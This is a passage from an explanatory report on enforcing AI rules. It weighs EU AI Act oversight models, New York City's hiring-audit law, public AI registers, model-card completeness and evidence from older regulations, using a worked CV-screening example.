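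Ireland chose the sectoral model and designated 15 existing bodies (Euronews, 2025). A medicines regulator, for example, already knows which errors injure patients and has inspectors who visit manufacturers. But if the same 20 specialists were divided among 15 bodies, most would have only one, and a regulator whose only specialist resigned could not test anything until it found a replacement. Ireland also planned a national AI office to coordinate the work. The sectoral approach is the AI Act's default for AI in regulated products.

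Under the pooled model, the sectoral regulator would choose the cases and make the legal decision, and a shared team would run the tests. The difficulty is deciding who pays for the team and whose case comes first. A voluntary pool is easy to cut, because each regulator can hope that the others will keep funding it. When two regulators need the same engineer, the smaller one will probably have to wait.

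For the CV tool, a combination would probably work best. An equality body could identify the groups most at risk, the market surveillance authority could obtain the file and data, and a shared team could maintain a secret set of test CVs to use on every hiring product. Reusing the set would spread the cost of preparing it across inspections. The authority should also choose some products at random instead of waiting for complaints, since New York City relied on complaints to enforce its law on hiring tools and received very few.

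## Evidence on whether the obligations work

The EU's high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027, so nobody can measure their effects yet. Researchers have instead studied the closest comparisons: New York City's law on hiring tools, government registers of AI systems, voluntary model cards, and older rules on pollution, privacy and medical devices. Their studies address four questions, which the CV-screening tool can illustrate.

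| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the document exist? | A search for the firm's test results or the council's impact assessment |
| Is it accurate? | An outsider's repeat of the tests on fresh CVs |
| Did the duty change the tool or its use? | A comparison with similar firms that had no such duty |
| Did harm fall? | The number of suitable applicants wrongly rejected, with and without the duty |

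A firm can document a risk accurately without reducing it. For example, it could record that its hiring tool misses 25% of qualified applicants with a career gap, and then sell the tool unchanged. Most of the AI studies count documents, because anyone can do that online, and none of them measures harm.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to choose people for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares the tool's results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Dividing the women's rate by the men's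 gives an "impact ratio" of 0.8.

US regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The audit also leaves out disability, so it would not reveal whether the CV tool marks down people whose career gaps come from illness.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits and notices from 391 employers in late 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might.

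| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without such jobs | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

These figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could buy the same tool, and only the one that gave its scores more weight than any other criterion would need an audit.

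When no audit can be found for an employer, an outsider cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The employer may have no tool of the kind the law covers, or may have decided that the law does not cover the one it has. It may not know about the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may be withholding a bad result. It may also have posted the audit where the students didn't find it, or sent its notices to candidates by email.

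Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city, which was the study's clearest sign of a change in conduct. It is unknown whether that employer's applicants fared better with human recruiters.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues examined the accuracy of the audits that employers and vendors did publish. They spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits, in 44 reports, from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The earlier study had found only nine such ratios among 386. The two results are not directly comparable, because an audit can contain a dozen ratios and counts towards the 53% if just one is below 0.8, and because the samples differ.

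Even the good ratios are doubtful, because in 83% of the audits the employer did not know the sex or race of some applicants. For example, a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women would have a ratio of 0.9. If another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and all of them were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would fall to 30% and the ratio to 0.6.

Under an extreme assumption about the missing applicants, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. If those applicants resembled the known ones, the share would be 28%. Both figures show that an apparently good audit cannot prove much, though neither measures how many tools discriminate.

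Some audits used invented test data. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores have the same distribution for every group, so with enough applicants the impact ratios will be close to 1 however biased the real tool is.

Gerchick and colleagues could find gaps and inconsistencies but could not run the tools, so they only partly answer the question about accuracy. They also could not tell whether the tools had improved, because only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a successor in 2024 and many reports did not identify the version tested.

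Employers also have a reason to withhold bad audit results. The maximum fine for a single continuing violation is $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost far more. In interviews for a related study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The EU's technical file is confidential, so an honest firm faces less risk that applicants will use its figures against it, but applicants also learn less.

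### The audit of the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the consumer protection department responsible, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

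The department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department did not use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office, which could have supplied the expertise.

All 32 companies had posted an audit, so this comparison tests how well the department reads documents, but not how many other employers failed to post a required audit. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it waits for complaints and misdirects most of them, so it would be unlikely to see such evidence even if it existed.

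The city fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It refused to investigate why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to commit to a full investigation of the 17 potential problems. Timko and Schmidt still expect stricter enforcement, though their company sells bias audits and would benefit from it.

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what happens when employers largely decide whether a law applies to them and officials rarely check, so it is a poor test of whether documentation can reduce discrimination. The EU also lets providers decide whether a system with a listed high-risk use is exempt, but they must register the exemption and show their reasons to an authority on request, which New York does not require.

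### Government registers and assessments

Governments have had trouble getting their own departments to comply. In Canada, Joanna Redden and colleagues at Western University published a register in 2024 of 303 automated tools that public bodies had used or tried. At the time, the federal portal held only 18 algorithmic impact assessments. These figures can't be used to calculate a compliance rate, because Canada's directive covers only federal systems that make or support certain decisions, and exempts many older ones. But the gap shows that an applicant could not rely on the portal to find out which tools the government used.

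In the United States, Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho checked up to 220 federal agencies for the inventories of AI uses required by a 2020 executive order. Nearly half of the agencies had published none, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported in December 2023 that 20 of 23 major agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five of the 20 had given complete information on every use. The office's review is one of the few that check what the documents contain as well as whether they exist, though even a complete inventory can describe a system that harms people.

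Britain's central government departments and public bodies that deal directly with the public must publish a record of each algorithmic tool covered by the country's transparency standard, according to the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*. Open Government Partnership counted 59 systems in the register and observed that a mandate alone does not bring immediate action. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported 36 new records over a few months, 26 of them from central government. A later, undated count in Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* gives 136 records from 73 bodies.

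The growth suggests that persistent support from a central team gets records written. But Pi, Li and Singh (2026) point out in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* that no regulator reviews the records and that a body faces no penalty for publishing nothing. In March 2026 the government evaluated how the records affect public understanding and trust, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. Trust is a questionable measure of success for records that nobody has checked, because a false record could also increase it.

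All these registers depend on officials to report their own systems, so a missing record is as hard to interpret as a missing audit in New York. The same problem arose in Australia, where ADM+S's *AI Transparency in Practice* identified 30 government bodies with no AI transparency statement, but the agency in charge considered them outside the policy. A reliable compliance rate would require an independent list of systems, which an auditor could compile from purchasing records.

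### How fully developers complete model cards

Model cards are mostly voluntary, so they show what developers write when no law compels them. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 models on the platform Hugging Face as of October 2022. Only 43% had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The table gives the share of cards with each section filled in.

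| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2% | 9% |

Developers describe how they built a model far more often than where it fails. Environmental sections are rare, and software filled in about 85% of them automatically. Automation can produce text that developers would otherwise leave out, but it works best for facts that a computer already records.

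*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of models had a model card by August 2025, and that half of the cards were no longer than about 240 words. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automatic tool to extract documentation for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The tool found a description of limitations for 17% of the models and a safety-risk assessment for 10%.

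The 17% matches the 2022 figure, but the samples and methods differ too much to conclude that nothing has improved. Some of the newer results are also implausible. The tool found no statement of intended use for any of the models, whereas *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that roughly 60 of 100 cards described uses the model was not meant for. The tool probably missed information that was there.

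Liang and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which one of them wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Downloads rose by 29% in one batch and hardly changed relative to similar models in the other. The experiment measured only downloads, so it cannot show whether people used the models more safely. It suggests that many developers could document much more with little effort if they have already run the tests.

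### Causal evidence from older rules

To find out whether a duty changes conduct, researchers need to compare organisations that have the duty with similar ones that do not. Older regimes offer a few such comparisons.

The closest match to the AI Act's risk-management duty may be American pollution-planning laws. Fourteen states required factories to study their use of toxic chemicals and write a plan to reduce it, but not to carry it out. In a 2007 study, Lori Bennear compared about 31,000 factories nationwide and found that those required to plan cut their releases by roughly 30% more than the others, although the effect faded after some years. The factories reported their own releases, so reported releases could have fallen more than actual ones.

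Privacy law provides evidence on whether obligations reduce harm. US states began at different times to require companies to tell people about data breaches. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti used these differences in timing to estimate in 2011 that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used about 15% fewer outside technology vendors just after the GDPR took effect in 2018, but the number had recovered by the end of the year. Neither study isolates the effect of impact assessments, the part of data protection law that the AI Act borrows.

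Evidence from medical devices is less favourable to regulation. Parker Rogers studied types of device that the US regulator had moved to a less strict class. Companies then brought out more new products, and deaths and serious injuries did not measurably increase. They fell for some types, which Rogers attributes to companies taking more care once they were more exposed to lawsuits. The regulator presumably chose devices that it already considered fairly safe, so the result does not show that surgical robots need less scrutiny.

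An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives more useful evidence on who should check the documents. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. AI providers choose and pay their notified bodies, and employers in New York choose and pay their auditors, so both arrangements resemble the one that failed in Gujarat.

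These results apply only partly to AI. An inspector can measure smoke from a chimney, and an injured patient knows that something went wrong, but an applicant whom the CV tool wrongly rejects usually doesn't know it, so she cannot sue or complain. Fear of lawsuits, which may have disciplined device makers, will therefore be weaker. Factories also change slowly, while the firm might release a new version of its tool every few weeks. The Indian experiment probably transfers best, because it concerns auditors' incentives, which are much the same in any industry.

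### Paperwork that changes nothing

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the theory of symbolic compliance from studies of American civil rights law. The law prohibited discrimination but did not explain in detail how employers could show that they complied. Employers responded by writing policies, opening equal-opportunity offices and setting up complaint procedures. Some of these changed how managers treated people, while others mainly made the company look lawful. Judges increasingly accepted the procedures as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked.

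The same could happen under the AI Act. The CV firm could set up a fairness committee that meets every quarter but has no power to delay a release, and an inspector short of time might accept its minutes as proof of good risk management. Critics cited by Pi and colleagues similarly call public registers "transparency theater".

Edelman's theory allows for some internal procedures to work. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly followed 708 American private employers over three decades. They found that making a person or committee responsible for diversity led to the broadest gains for women and Black people in management, while training and performance ratings had the least effect. If the same is true of AI, the most valuable part of a firm's quality system may be the naming of a person who must stop a biased release.

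### Records as leverage and evidence

Defenders of documentation answer that it gives employees evidence to support their concerns. Suppose a developer at the CV firm thinks the tool treats career gaps unfairly. Without a duty to test, her manager can dismiss her concern as opinion. If the technical file must include the error rate, someone has to measure it, and a manager who ignores a rate of 25% must record that decision.

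Pi and colleagues argue that preparing and maintaining a register entry can change how an organisation works, even if few outsiders read it. The evidence for this is thin. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 practitioners and found that record-keeping was widespread and reshaped people's work, but that some employees resisted it. Staff who know that a log may be used against them can move awkward conversations to the phone. The survey relied on practitioners' accounts of their workplaces, so it could not establish whether their AI systems became safer.

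Britain's Post Office scandal shows the value and limits of records. More than 900 people who ran local branches were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon, a faulty accounting system. Its supplier, Fujitsu, kept a log of known errors for years, but the prosecutions continued. When branch managers sued, the log helped persuade a High Court judge in 2019 that the software was unreliable. Horizon was ordinary software, but the lesson applies equally to AI. A record can help people obtain justice long after the harm if somebody kept it and a court can order its release, but preventing the harm requires someone with the power to act to read it in time.

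### Two complaints about the 2026 amendments

Critics attacked the Digital Omnibus from opposite directions. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and says they mainly bought time. That description of the amendments fits much of the Act. For example, a provider of a hiring tool must still complete all nine parts of the technical file. It fits machinery makers less well, because their products have moved almost entirely to a separate regulation.

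Others objected that the EU was giving up protection. In November 2025, 127 civil society groups and trade unions condemned the Commission's wider package of digital reforms as a historic retreat on digital rights. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities warned against ending the duty to register systems that providers consider exempt. Parliament and the Council kept that duty in a weaker form, but they also accepted the delay, which probably matters more.

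The worked example illustrates the harm the delay could cause. Suppose the firm had first sold its original tool to the council just after 2 August 2026. The tool would have had to comply from the start under the old timetable, but the new one allows the firm to leave the design unchanged until August 2030. The original version wrongly rejects 60 more people a year than the retrained one, or 240 over four years. But the delay causes that harm only if the duties would have made the firm retrain the tool, and no study of the AI Act can yet show that they would.

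Both complaints may be partly right. A long file can be expensive to write and still do little for applicants, while a single well-enforced test might do more at lower cost. The Commission could use the delay to find out, by measuring the error rates of a sample of hiring tools before December 2027 and again two years later. Older tools that remain exempt would provide a comparison, though an imperfect one, because companies with weaker products have more reason to sell before the duties begin. Without measurements from before that date, researchers will again be able to count documents but unable to tell whether the duties protected applicants.
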